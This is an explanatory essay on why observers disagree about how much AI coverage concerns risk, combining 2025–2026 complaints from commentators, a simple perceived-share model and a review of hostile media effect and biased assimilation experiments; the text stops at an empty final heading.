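# Why observers disagree about how much AI discourse concerns risk

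## Opposite complaints about AI coverage, and how they can arise

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) by journalists, governments, companies and researchers covers both the technology's expected benefits and its feared harms, which range from biased software and lost jobs to human extinction. People who follow the discussion disagree about its balance. Some think it dwells on danger, while others think it promotes the technology and neglects the danger. Sometimes they are describing the same outlets in the same months, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the observers rather than the coverage. The size of that part matters to an editor or conference organizer who is told that their coverage or program is lopsided, because changing it may not satisfy anyone.

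*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, brings together several of these complaints. Technologists had complained to him privately that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", and the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton had called AI coverage "sensationalised crap" in the Guardian some years earlier. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, criticizes what she calls the "AI panic", in which journalists emphasize possible extinction and so draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and the technology's environmental harm. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that news organizations hype AI in every boom without checking what they printed in earlier ones. Nielsen largely sides with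 Gebru, since most of the studies he cites find the coverage positive and led by industry.

That finding does not settle Weiss-Blatt's complaint, because it concerns the tone of coverage and her complaint is about risk share. *Tone* is how positive or negative a text is about AI. *Risk share* is the proportion of a body of material that concerns risk or harm, under a stated rule for deciding what counts. An upbeat report about engineers who have learned to detect when a model is lying has a positive tone, even though its subject is risk. A scathing review of a useless chatbot is negative but may not mention risk at all. Press coverage could therefore be positive on average and still give extinction more space than Weiss-Blatt thinks it deserves.

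### Complaints from 2025 and 2026

People who worry about catastrophe have complained of neglect. Shakeel Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, a contribution to Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025, wrote that most journalists respond with "an eyeroll and a scoff" to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. He compared this to the decades when reporters failed to take climate change seriously, and asked newsrooms to expand their AI coverage and stop treating AGI as a marketing stunt. Hashim edits the publication Transformer and was then grants director at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI. *The case for journalism on AI*, a post by another Tarbell employee, cites his estimate that only about 20 journalists in the world cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time.

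The opposite complaint involves the same organization. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, says Tarbell's grants buy coverage of AI as a "slow-motion apocalypse", at an average of more than $7,600 per article. Hashim and the newsletter need not disagree about any particular article. A grant program could pay for dozens of alarming stories while most reporters kept scoffing, and both sides could then cite real examples.

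The descriptions differed even more around the turn of 2026. In late 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that AI gets "far too little discussion" in Congress and the media. His article covered job losses, surveillance, data centers and the possible loss of human control. According to TechSpot, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that "90% of the messaging" was about the end of the world and pessimism, and that this scared people away from investments that would make AI safer. About ten weeks later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote on a podcast page titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that, after the extinction warnings of a few years earlier, people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

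Unlike most of these complaints, Huang's includes a number, though he almost certainly didn't count anything to get 90%. The figure is also loosely defined. "Messaging" presumably includes executives' speeches and lobbying as well as news, and Huang grouped pessimism with the apocalypse, so a gloomy article about an investment bubble would count toward the 90%. By July he had narrowed his complaint. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he dismissed the idea that AI will end humanity as "complete nonsense" and asked Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy.

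Mitch Howe, in *Against the AI framing multiverse*, tried to quantify the complaint that coverage neglects AI risk. Howe works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Over about six months, he and his colleagues collected roughly 3,400 media items and had an AI model list up to four unstated assumptions behind each, then group the assumptions every week. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on April 10, 2026, Howe saw a modest rise in items that treated AI as a threat to human existence. These were soon outnumbered by items that called such fears dangerous fearmongering or a cynical way to inflate company valuations. Howe calls the method crude and asks readers not to rely on the charts. The tally is also open to opposite readings, because the dismissive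 items were themselves about extinction risk. Someone counting by subject would say that the attack set off a wave of coverage of AI doom, even though someone counting by the position taken would say that the press buried the concern.

In September 2026 the material itself changed. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon in public and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Complaints about excess followed within days, and they came from people with little else in common:

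- Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected to a "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" when AI was already doing harm.
- Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writing for the Intercept, called talk of existential risk a convenient way for executives to avoid the harms already known, and pointed to the growing opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms.
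- Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press obsession with doomsday hid something deadlier, namely that American regulators no longer function.
- Jorge Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, writing for a conservative media watchdog, accused two of the three network newscasts of echoing "hysterical fears" in support of a campaign to let the AI industry capture its regulators.

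Bonilla's case shows that a complaint about coverage may have little to do with the subject covered. He said all three networks led with the same story that evening, yet he faulted two and praised the third, which he thought had let viewers decide for themselves. A count of stories about AI risk would have been the same for all three.

The complaints have continued. In November, Émile Torres's *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) objected that major outlets still give a platform to people such as Coxon, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Nate Soares while knowing little about the movement they come from. Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) had made a related objection to a documentary in April. It placed a pioneering computer scientist beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the extinction thesis, which in her view gave the two an equal standing that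 the evidence does not support. Someone who agrees with her would think that even an equal split gives the extinction thesis too much attention.

### Partisans, and why there are more than two sides

Researchers who study reactions to news call a person with a strong prior position on the issue a *partisan*, whether or not the position follows party lines. The positions here do not. Lennard, who writes from the left, and Bonilla, who writes from the right, both objected to the same burst of extinction talk, while Sanders, also on the left, has spent the past year asking for more attention to AI's dangers, including the loss of human control.

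At least three groups have reason to feel ignored. People who worry about present harms, like Lennard, see attention going to a speculative apocalypse. People who worry about catastrophe, like Howe, see their concern treated as fearmongering or a sales pitch. People who favor fast development, like Huang, see fear crowding out discussion of the benefits. An article about extinction can offend the first and third groups for different reasons. Huang would call it doom, while Lennard, who asks whether the executives' warnings are just more hype that draws in investment, might call it promotion. Axios reported the same split over Hubinger's post, which many people took for either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

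Someone in Lennard's position therefore thinks there is too much coverage of catastrophe and too little of present harm, and a single figure for "risk" would hide both complaints.

### Four sources of disagreement

A simple model helps to separate what these people disagree about. Take a body of material, such as a month of news or a conference program, and let x stand for one item in it. An observer's perceived risk share is

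perceived share = Σ a(x)r(x) / Σ a(x)

where the sums run over all the items. The weight a(x) reflects how much the item counts in the observer's exposure and memory: it is zero for an article that the observer never saw or has wholly forgotten, and large for one that the observer saw everywhere and still recalls. The term r(x) is 1 if the observer classifies the item as being about risk and 0 if not. The *warranted share* is the risk share that the observer thinks the material ought to have. The complaint is then the difference:

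complaint = perceived share − warranted share

Observers complain that AI coverage says too much about risk when they perceive more of it than they want, and too little when they perceive less. Two observers can reach opposite complaints because they saw different items (exposure), remembered different ones (memory), sorted the same items differently (classification), or want different amounts of risk coverage (standards).

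Suppose a conference has 20 sessions, of which five deal with harms (including two on catastrophe), six with governance and testing, and nine with uses of AI. Observers A and B attend every session and remember them all equally well, so a(x) is the same for every session. A counts harms and governance as risk talk, and thinks risk talk should take up about a fifth of the program. B counts only catastrophe, and thinks it should take up half.

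| Observer and rule | Sessions counted as risk | Perceived share | Warranted share | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, own rule | 11 | 55% | 20% | +35 points |
| B, own rule | 2 | 10% | 50% | −40 points |
| A, counting the harm sessions | 5 | 25% | 20% | +5 points |
| B, counting the harm sessions | 5 | 25% | 50% | −25 points |

A leaves convinced that the organizers were obsessed with danger, while B is convinced that they ignored it, and their complaints are 75 points apart. If both had counted the five harm sessions, the gap would have been 30 points. Their different classifications therefore account for 45 of the 75 points, and their different standards account for the other 30.

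If the two observers use the same rule, their complaints differ by 30 points whichever rule it is. They would be +35 and +5 under A's broad rule, and −10 and −40 under B's narrow rule. How the observers settle what counts as risk can still determine the direction of their complaints, because both would find too much about risk under the broad rule and too little under the narrow one.

Exposure and memory affect the perceived share through a(x). If an observer counts only the five harm sessions as risk but remembers each of them twice as vividly as the rest, the perceived share rises from 25% to 40%, because the harm sessions now carry a weight of 10 out of 25. Another observer, who remembers all sessions equally well but attended ten, four of them on harms, would also arrive at 40%, so nobody could tell the two apart by their complaints.

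The sources of disagreement can also interact. Doubling the weight of the harm sessions adds 15 percentage points for someone who counts only harms, but 9 for someone who also counts governance (from 55% to 64%). When observers differ in both memory and classification, the share of their disagreement attributed to each depends on which is equalized first.

The model doesn't account for the many articles that mix risk and benefit, which would require values of r(x) between 0 and 1. It also doesn't cover complaints that aren't about the number of items, such as Bonilla's objection to the framing of two newscasts or Weiss-Blatt's objection to the film, which concerned who deserves a hearing. Most complainants also never state a warranted share. Huang gave a perceived share of 90% without saying what figure would be acceptable, and Sanders's "far too little" gives only the direction of the gap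 between the two shares.

### What different kinds of study can show

Experimenters can hold exposure fixed by giving everyone the same report. If opposing partisans still disagree about it, as they do in what psychologists call the hostile media effect, the cause must be differences in memory, classification or standards. Experimenters can separate these by asking participants what they recall, how they label particular passages, and what they think a fair report would have included. But participants read one assigned article instead of choosing among hundreds, so these experiments cannot measure how much everyday disagreement comes from people reading different things. Most such experiments also concern subjects other than AI.

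Surveys reach people in their ordinary surroundings and can show how common each complaint is and who makes it. But when a respondent calls AI news too negative, that answer combines all four sources of disagreement, and the interviewer seldom knows what the person has read. Asking people separately what share of coverage they think is about risk and what share they want would at least isolate their standards.

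In a content analysis, researchers classify a set of texts by written rules, known as a codebook, and count the results. In the model's terms, they usually give every item the same weight and apply the same r(x) to all of them. The resulting risk share does not depend on anyone's memory. Comparing outlets shows how much differences in exposure could make observers disagree, and recounting the same texts under another codebook shows how much differences in classification could. The counts do not show what any particular reader saw or remembered. Nor do they show what risk share is warranted, since that depends on how likely and how bad an observer thinks the dangers are, and on what the observer thinks news or a conference is for.

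## Experiments that show the same news to opposing sides

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed the same television news to students on opposite sides of the Middle East conflict, and each side thought the news favored the other. This was the first reliable demonstration of the *hostile media effect*.

The result looked odd at the time because earlier work suggested the opposite. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, which had mixed results on whether executions deter crime. Each side took the evidence that suited it at face value and dismissed the rest by pointing to its flaws, and the two sides ended up further apart. If people show this *biased assimilation* with news too, they should come away from a balanced report feeling vindicated. Vallone and colleagues argued that the same habit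 leads to complaints about news. After years of accepting evidence that suits them and finding fault with the rest, partisans believe that nearly all the good evidence is on their side, so a report that treats the two sides equally looks slanted to them.

### Weak results from the 1980 election

The researchers had trouble finding the effect at first, although they had noticed that people on both sides of the 1980 presidential campaign accused the press of bias. For example, two readers of Time wrote in about the same profile of Ronald Reagan. One called it "a slick hatchet job", and the other asked why the magazine didn't simply endorse him.

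Three days before the vote, the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters. Most of them (66%) said the media had generally been fair and impartial. Of those who saw a bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. The figure was 83% for Jimmy Carter's supporters, 96% for Reagan's and 88% for those of John Anderson, the third candidate. But these percentages came from only about 50 people. The survey also couldn't rule out differences in exposure, since the voters who saw a bias might have been following different news from those who didn't.

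After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate specific newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and most had lost interest in the campaign. The result showed that people do not automatically report hostility when a psychologist asks whether an article is biased.

### The Beirut experiment

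In September 1982, after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American newscasts covered Israel's responsibility for days. Within six weeks, Vallone and colleagues had recruited 144 Stanford students, some through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight of the students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. From the start, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre on average, and the pro-Arab students 57%.

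The students watched six network news segments, 36 minutes in all, which the researchers had chosen because they offered the most detail and footage. Most watched in small groups that mixed all three camps. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, with these average answers:

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
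| Standards applied to Israel (1 = higher than for other countries, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention to Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

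The question about attention most resembles the complaints about AI. One side said the programs focused too much on Israel's role and the other said too little, although everyone had watched the same 36 minutes. The two sides also remembered the content differently. Pro-Israeli students estimated a share of unfavorable references more than twice as high as pro-Arab students did, a gap of 31 percentage points. The researchers did not count the references, so the table does not show whose estimate was more accurate.

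Both groups also expected the programs to turn neutral viewers against their side. The researchers gave this answer particular weight, because partisans would presumably rather believe that an open-minded viewer would agree with them. The answer suggests that the two sides had formed different impressions of the programs, and weren't just describing the same impression differently.

The researchers tested whether these different impressions accounted for the whole dispute over fairness. They used an analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for another variable, in this case the content that each student perceived. The gap in perceived bias remained large after the adjustment (F(1, 92) = 30.89, p < .001), as did the gaps over standards and attention. A pro-Israeli and a pro-Arab student who had reported the same mix of content would therefore still have disagreed about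 bias. The researchers concluded that partisans perceived or remembered different content and also judged the same perceived content against different ideas of what was fair.

The second half of that conclusion is somewhat less certain than the statistics suggest. A few questions about percentages measure a person's impression of 36 minutes of television only roughly, and any differences in impression they miss stay in the adjusted gap and look like differences in standards. Later experimenters designed sharper tests to separate recall, classification and standards.

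On both sides, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more bias against their side (r = .31 for pro-Israeli students and −.41 for pro-Arab students, where positive values mean more perceived bias against Israel). This could be because people who know more can think of more that a report left out. Emotion could also explain the pattern, since students who claimed more knowledge also tended to care more (r = .74), although self-rated knowledge predicted perceived bias better. The researchers had tried to measure knowledge directly with a 16-item quiz, but ran into disputes over which answers were correct.

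### Why the neutral viewers were not referees

The neutral students' average rating of 3.8 was closer to a fair score of 5 than either partisan group's, but still on the "biased against Israel" side. On every question in the study, their answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students than to those of the pro-Arab students, and their estimates of favorable and unfavorable references were almost the same as the pro-Israeli estimates. Later accounts tend to simplify this result. For instance, the chapter on the effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes neutral viewers as finding the coverage relatively balanced.

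Vallone and colleagues declined to conclude that the pro-Israeli students had seen the programs accurately and the pro-Arab students had not. American opinion generally favored Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned toward Israel without realizing it. Only the less knowledgeable neutrals shared the pro-Israeli view of the coverage, while those who knew about as much as a typical partisan held views midway between those of the two camps. The researchers left the question of who was right to a careful content analysis.

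Likewise, someone with no settled view of AI may not be a neutral judge of whether coverage of it is fair, because that person may have absorbed whatever attitude is common. News cannot lean toward both sides at once, so in the Beirut case at least one group was wrong about the direction of the bias, if both meant the same thing by "fair". But disagreement alone does not prove that the coverage was balanced.

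### How large the effect is

Experimenters have since found the effect with news on many other topics. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002) studied the 1997 Teamsters strike against the delivery company UPS, and found that union and company partisans both saw neutral coverage as biased against their own side. In a 2015 review, Perloff counted scores of experiments and surveys that had extended the original finding.

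In a 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies, Hansen and Kim found an average correlation of r = .296, a moderate effect (95% confidence interval .223 to .367). The size of the effect varied with people's involvement in the issue, but not with whether the news was in a newspaper or whether the study was an experiment or a survey.

Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, repeated the meta-analysis with stricter rules. Krismer objected that the earlier meta-analysis and Perloff's review both mixed experiments with surveys about news in general, where nobody knows what the respondents had seen and some of them might have been right about the bias. Krismer kept only experiments in which two opposing groups judged the same material on a scale that ran from bias against one side to bias against the other. These 23 studies, with 46 comparisons, had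 an average effect of g = 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), where g is the difference between the two sides' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, g = 0.67 means that the ratings of two people, one chosen at random from each side, would differ in the predicted direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hansen and Kim's correlation converts to about 0.62 on the same scale, so the two averages agree fairly well.

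The Beirut experiment is by far the best known, and its effect is the largest of the 46 comparisons, at 2.24, or about 94% on the same measure. Anyone who learns about the hostile media effect from that study alone will expect it to be far larger than it usually is.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular topic. About 80% of the variation in Krismer's data came from differences between studies, and less than 8% from chance differences in who took part. Some comparisons found no effect, and some found a slightly negative one, meaning that partisans thought the coverage favored their own side. An experiment on AI could plausibly fall anywhere in this range.

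The effect also seemed to shrink by about 0.06 with each later year of publication. This trend is hard to interpret because the Beirut study, the oldest in the set, had an extreme result that strongly influences it, and the next oldest study dates from 2001. A straight-line decline would have eliminated the effect by the early 2020s, but Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, still found it in two preregistered experiments with more than 800 people each. Americans judged neutral reports about police conduct and Covid rules as biased when they came from an outlet on the opposing political side.

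### When the coverage really does lean

Most experimenters try to write or choose a balanced report, but much coverage isn't balanced. In 2001 Gunther and colleagues introduced a weaker version of the effect that covers slanted reports too. In this *relative hostile media effect*, both sides agree about which way a report leans but disagree about how far. For example, viewers might rate a television segment that treats AI mainly as a threat, using a scale on which 1 means biased in favor of AI, 5 means fair and 9 means biased against it. If people who fear AI rate the segment 6 and enthusiasts rate it 8, both groups think it leans against AI, but the enthusiasts find it more hostile.

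In the three online experiments in *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions*, viewers in general could tell that opinionated news programs were more biased than ordinary news. But how much bias they saw, particularly in the host, depended on whether they agreed with what they heard.

Krismer found an average effect of 0.83 in comparisons where the two sides saw bias in opposite directions, and 0.35 where they agreed on the direction. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It is also partly due to how Krismer sorted the comparisons, which was by whether the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. Averages that are far apart are more likely to do so.

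The relative effect is probably the more useful of the two for AI, because many of the complaints from 2025 and 2026 concern columns, podcasts and documentaries that don't try to be balanced. Two people could agree that a documentary is alarmist and still argue bitterly about how alarmist it is.

### How much people care

Researchers usually say that the effect grows with involvement, meaning how much an issue matters to a person. The failed follow-ups to the 1980 survey and Hansen and Kim's meta-analysis both suggest this. Krismer, however, found no clear difference. The average effect was 0.62 in studies that selected people with strong views and 0.81 in the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two analyses measured involvement differently. Hansen and Kim treated people recruited from interest groups as highly involved and randomly chosen people as less so, while Krismer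 looked at whether the experimenters had screened out participants with moderate opinions. Krismer acknowledged that this was a crude proxy for involvement.

"Involvement" also covers several kinds of concern, and not all of them are linked to seeing the news as hostile, according to the chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*. South Korean students whose view of an issue was tied to their personal and social values were more likely to see the news as hostile, but those whom the issue would affect personally were not. In another study, identifying with a group was associated with seeing the news as less favorable, while holding an extreme attitude was associated with seeing it as more favorable. If these findings carry over to AI, a campaigner who treats AI as a moral cause may be quicker to see coverage as hostile than a translator who is about to lose work to AI.

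Perceived bias also depends on what readers are doing at the time. *(Mis)perception of bias in print media* (Litovsky, 2021), a study of 102 people, found that participants saw less bias in a newspaper article when they evaluated specific aspects of it. Partisans may also treat bad news as biased. In an experiment with 863 people on coverage of state polls in the 2016 election, Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020) found that partisans tended to see the articles as biased against their candidate, and more so when the candidate was behind.

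### The size of the audience

Partisans who see support for their side in a mixed pair of studies but hostility in a mixed news report may be reacting to who else will read the report. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested this idea using the controversy over genetically modified food. The participants were biotechnology researchers who favored the technology and members of a food cooperative who opposed it. All read the same information, but some believed it was from a national newspaper and others believed it was a college student's essay.

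Readers who took the text for a news story reacted in the usual way. According to UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, neutral readers called it fair, the researchers thought it was biased against modified food, and the cooperative's members thought it favored the biotechnology side. The effect disappeared when readers took the text for a student essay. On some measures it reversed, and partisans thought the essay supported their own view. Krismer calculated a gap between the sides of 0.81 for the news story and 0.12 for the essay, and the essay's gap could easily be zero.

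Gunther and Schmitt suggested that the size of the audience explains this. When people read something that few others will see, they compare it with their own opinion and notice what supports it. When they think millions will read it, they worry about how it will influence others, and points that help the other side seem dangerous. The explanation fits an older finding that people expect mass media to sway others more than themselves.

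A student essay differs from a newspaper story in more than its audience, since readers may also expect less of a student or suspect a student of fewer hidden motives. In 2006, Gunther and Liebhart returned to genetically modified food and varied the context again. Accounts of their results differ in emphasis. One recent summary reports a strong effect when the supposed author was a journalist and no effect when it was a student. Krismer sorted the study's four comparisons by audience. The two versions meant for a wide audience gave effects of 0.50 and 0.55, and the two meant for a small one gave 0.02 and −0.16. Audience therefore seems to matter a great deal, though readers can also infer a wide audience from a journalist's byline.

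Across all the studies in Krismer's set, the average effect was 0.71 for material with a wide reach and 0.20 for material with a narrow one. The narrow-reach average is based on only five comparisons from three studies, and the difference between the two averages narrowly missed statistical significance. One of those three studies found effects of about 0.5 even with a small audience. It is therefore plausible that wider reach increases the effect, but much of the evidence comes from one research group and one topic.

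It could still help explain part of the AI debate, because much of the disputed material began as technical papers, company reports or conference talks, which few people outside the field read. If reach matters, an AI enthusiast might be bothered very little by a passage about loss of human control in a conference paper, and a good deal by the same passage on the evening news.

Complaints from both sides don't show that a report is good, because partisans complain about bad reports as well as balanced ones. The experiments therefore don't fully support Ron Seely, a Wisconsin journalist who told the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences that "I feel I've done my job if both sides complain". Environmental groups and utilities had both complained about his article on mercury emissions. Gunther drew a more modest lesson, that journalists shouldn't overreact to accusations of bias,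 and added that news can certainly be biased.

### The apparent source

People also judge a report by its apparent source. Several experiments in the *Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* chapter changed only the name of the outlet. Sports fans found a balanced story about their team less hostile when it came from their hometown newspaper than from a rival town's. Indonesian students thought an article was biased against Christians when it was attributed to a Muslim newspaper, and biased against Muslims when it was attributed to a Christian one. These experiments don't show whether readers skip the text and rely on what they know about the outlet, or whether their expectations change how they read each sentence.

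Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz found that coming from an opposing outlet made neutral news seem biased, even after they accounted for people's prior beliefs about the outlet and the content. The perceived bias had little effect on people's willingness to share the news. Kaufhold (2024), however, found in a survey experiment with 1,332 Americans that partisans considered content from the other side hostile, but not the outlets themselves, Fox News and MSNBC.

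Readers who distrust Tarbell, the organization whose grants The Dossier attacked, might similarly find the same AI article more alarmist if it discloses a Tarbell grant. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### AI as the author

Readers who suspect journalists of taking sides might see a machine as more impartial. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) tested this with two preregistered experiments on gun regulation in the United States, the first in September 2022 with 408 people and the second in November 2022 with 789.

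All participants read the same article, supposedly from USA Today, which gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against. Only the byline varied, naming a human journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they thought the author opposed their side.

Readers perceived less hostility with the AI byline than with the human one. The differences were modest: 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, or roughly 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. The average rating was below the middle of the scale in both experiments (3.6 and 2.6), so most readers did not think the author was especially hostile. The joint byline made no overall difference in either experiment.

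Huh and colleagues had expected people who liked AI to respond most strongly to the AI byline. They report the opposite:

| Attitude to AI | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Moderate | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Positive | −0.25 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

The researchers suggest that people with a low opinion of AI were pleasantly surprised by a competent article, while people who admired AI had expected one. However, the researchers describe their attitude questions, such as whether AI will benefit humankind, as running from 1 for "agree" to 7 for "disagree", and they don't mention reversing the scores. If nobody reversed them, the groups in the table are the wrong way round and the original prediction was correct. The data are public, so this would be easy to check. The overall effect of the byline doesn't depend on how these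 questions were scored.

As planned in advance, the researchers excluded participants who could not correctly say who had written the article. This removed about a fifth of the people recruited, so the results describe only readers who noticed the byline. The fieldwork also took place before most people had used a modern chatbot. People who see an AI byline in 2026 have far more experience with AI, and possibly more resentment of it.

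In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment on political news, people saw AI journalists as less biased than human journalists but trusted them less. A reader can believe that a machine has no political agenda and still not want to get the news from it.

### AI as the subject

None of these experiments used news about AI. Researchers who study both perceived bias and AI have mostly made AI the author or source of the message. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) examines whether people in China perceive hostility in foreign and domestic chatbots that correct climate misinformation. Other experimenters have given people articles about the benefits or risks of AI and measured how the articles changed their opinions of the technology. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows the same report about AI to supporters and critics of the technology and asks each group whether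 the report is fair.

The studies of genetically modified food are the closest parallel. They also concern a new technology with uncertain long-term harms, and they compared scientists who worked on it with citizens who opposed it. Based on their results, a balanced article about AI would probably seem alarmist to AI developers and promotional to AI's opponents, at least if both groups thought many people would read it. How strongly they would disagree is unknown, because the effect varies so much from one topic to the next.

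Strong wording could make coverage seem more biased. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, an experiment with about 180 Americans plus a control group, balanced articles seemed more biased when a language model had rewritten them in extreme language. Even an article that carefully weighs the arguments has to use some strong words to report a warning about human extinction.

An experiment on AI would also need a different questionnaire. A scale from "biased against AI" to "biased in favor of AI" works for two camps, but the AI debate has more. If Lennard and Howe read the same even-handed article about extinction, both might call it biased in favor of AI, Lennard for hyping the technology and Howe for giving the skeptics too much room. They would give the same answer even though Lennard wants less coverage of extinction and Howe wants more. Experimenters could tell them apart by asking the Beirut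 study's question about attention separately for catastrophe, present harms and benefits.

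## Experiments on why each side judges the same report differently

Partisans tend to see mixed research evidence as supporting their views but mixed television news as hostile to their side. An explanation of the hostile media effect should account for both results, ideally without assuming that people reason differently about research and television.

### Support from mixed evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic example of the first result. Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment, describe the procedure. Lord and colleagues used a class survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates to pick 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favor and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study followed murder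 rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

The students first saw a card with a study's result and said how it had changed their views. They then saw a second card with the study's method and the criticisms of it, rated the study, and reported again on how their views had changed. All the answers used scales from −8 to 8:

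| Average answer | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study that found deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study that found none? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change of view after both studies (positive = toward capital punishment) | 1.5 | −1.7 |

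The ratings show biased assimilation, since each side preferred the study that agreed with it. But the opponents rated even the study on their own side close to zero, so their preference came from how harshly they judged the unwelcome one. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports a similar result from two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker.

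The two groups of students reacted differently only after they read each study's method and the criticisms of it. When they had seen only the result cards, both groups said they had moved in the direction of each result. Supporters of capital punishment reported a shift of 0.7 points against it after reading that it did not deter murder. After reading the method and criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favor. Opponents first reported a shift of 0.4 points in favor after reading that capital punishment did deter murder, then a shift of 0.9 points against it after reading the details of that study.

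Whether people really move further apart is much less certain, because the students estimated how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarization in reported changes of attitude. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. Guess and Coppock closely reproduced the lopsided ratings with 118 people in 2014, but they object that the original experiment had no control condition. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. People can apparently call a study poor and still learn something from it. The lopsided ratings, which have held up well, are the result that matters for the puzzle about news.

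### How different standards could produce both results

Suppose a text on capital punishment contains five arguments for it and five against. A supporter accepts four of the arguments for it and only one of those against. This reader would say the text supports capital punishment, because four of the five arguments they accept favor it. They would also say the text is unfair, because it gives half its space to a side that they think has only one good argument.

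In the terms of the earlier conference example, the reader perceives a favorable share of 50% but thinks 80% is warranted. An opponent who discounts the arguments in the opposite way also perceives 50% but thinks 20% is warranted. Each finishes more confident in their own view and with a complaint about the text. This is the *different standards* explanation, in which partisans agree on what a report contains but disagree on what a fair one would contain.

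The questions that researchers asked may therefore explain part of the puzzle. Lord and colleagues had students judge two studies without asking whether the researchers had been fair to include both. Vallone and colleagues asked whether television news was fair, but not how good the arguments were.

But the questions can't be the whole explanation. Gunther and Schmitt gave partisans the same text and the same questions, and the partisans saw the text as hostile to their side only when they thought it was a news story rather than a student's essay. Someone who favors the different-standards explanation could reply that nobody expects a student to be balanced. To settle this, researchers had to look at how readers treated particular passages.

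### What each mechanism predicts

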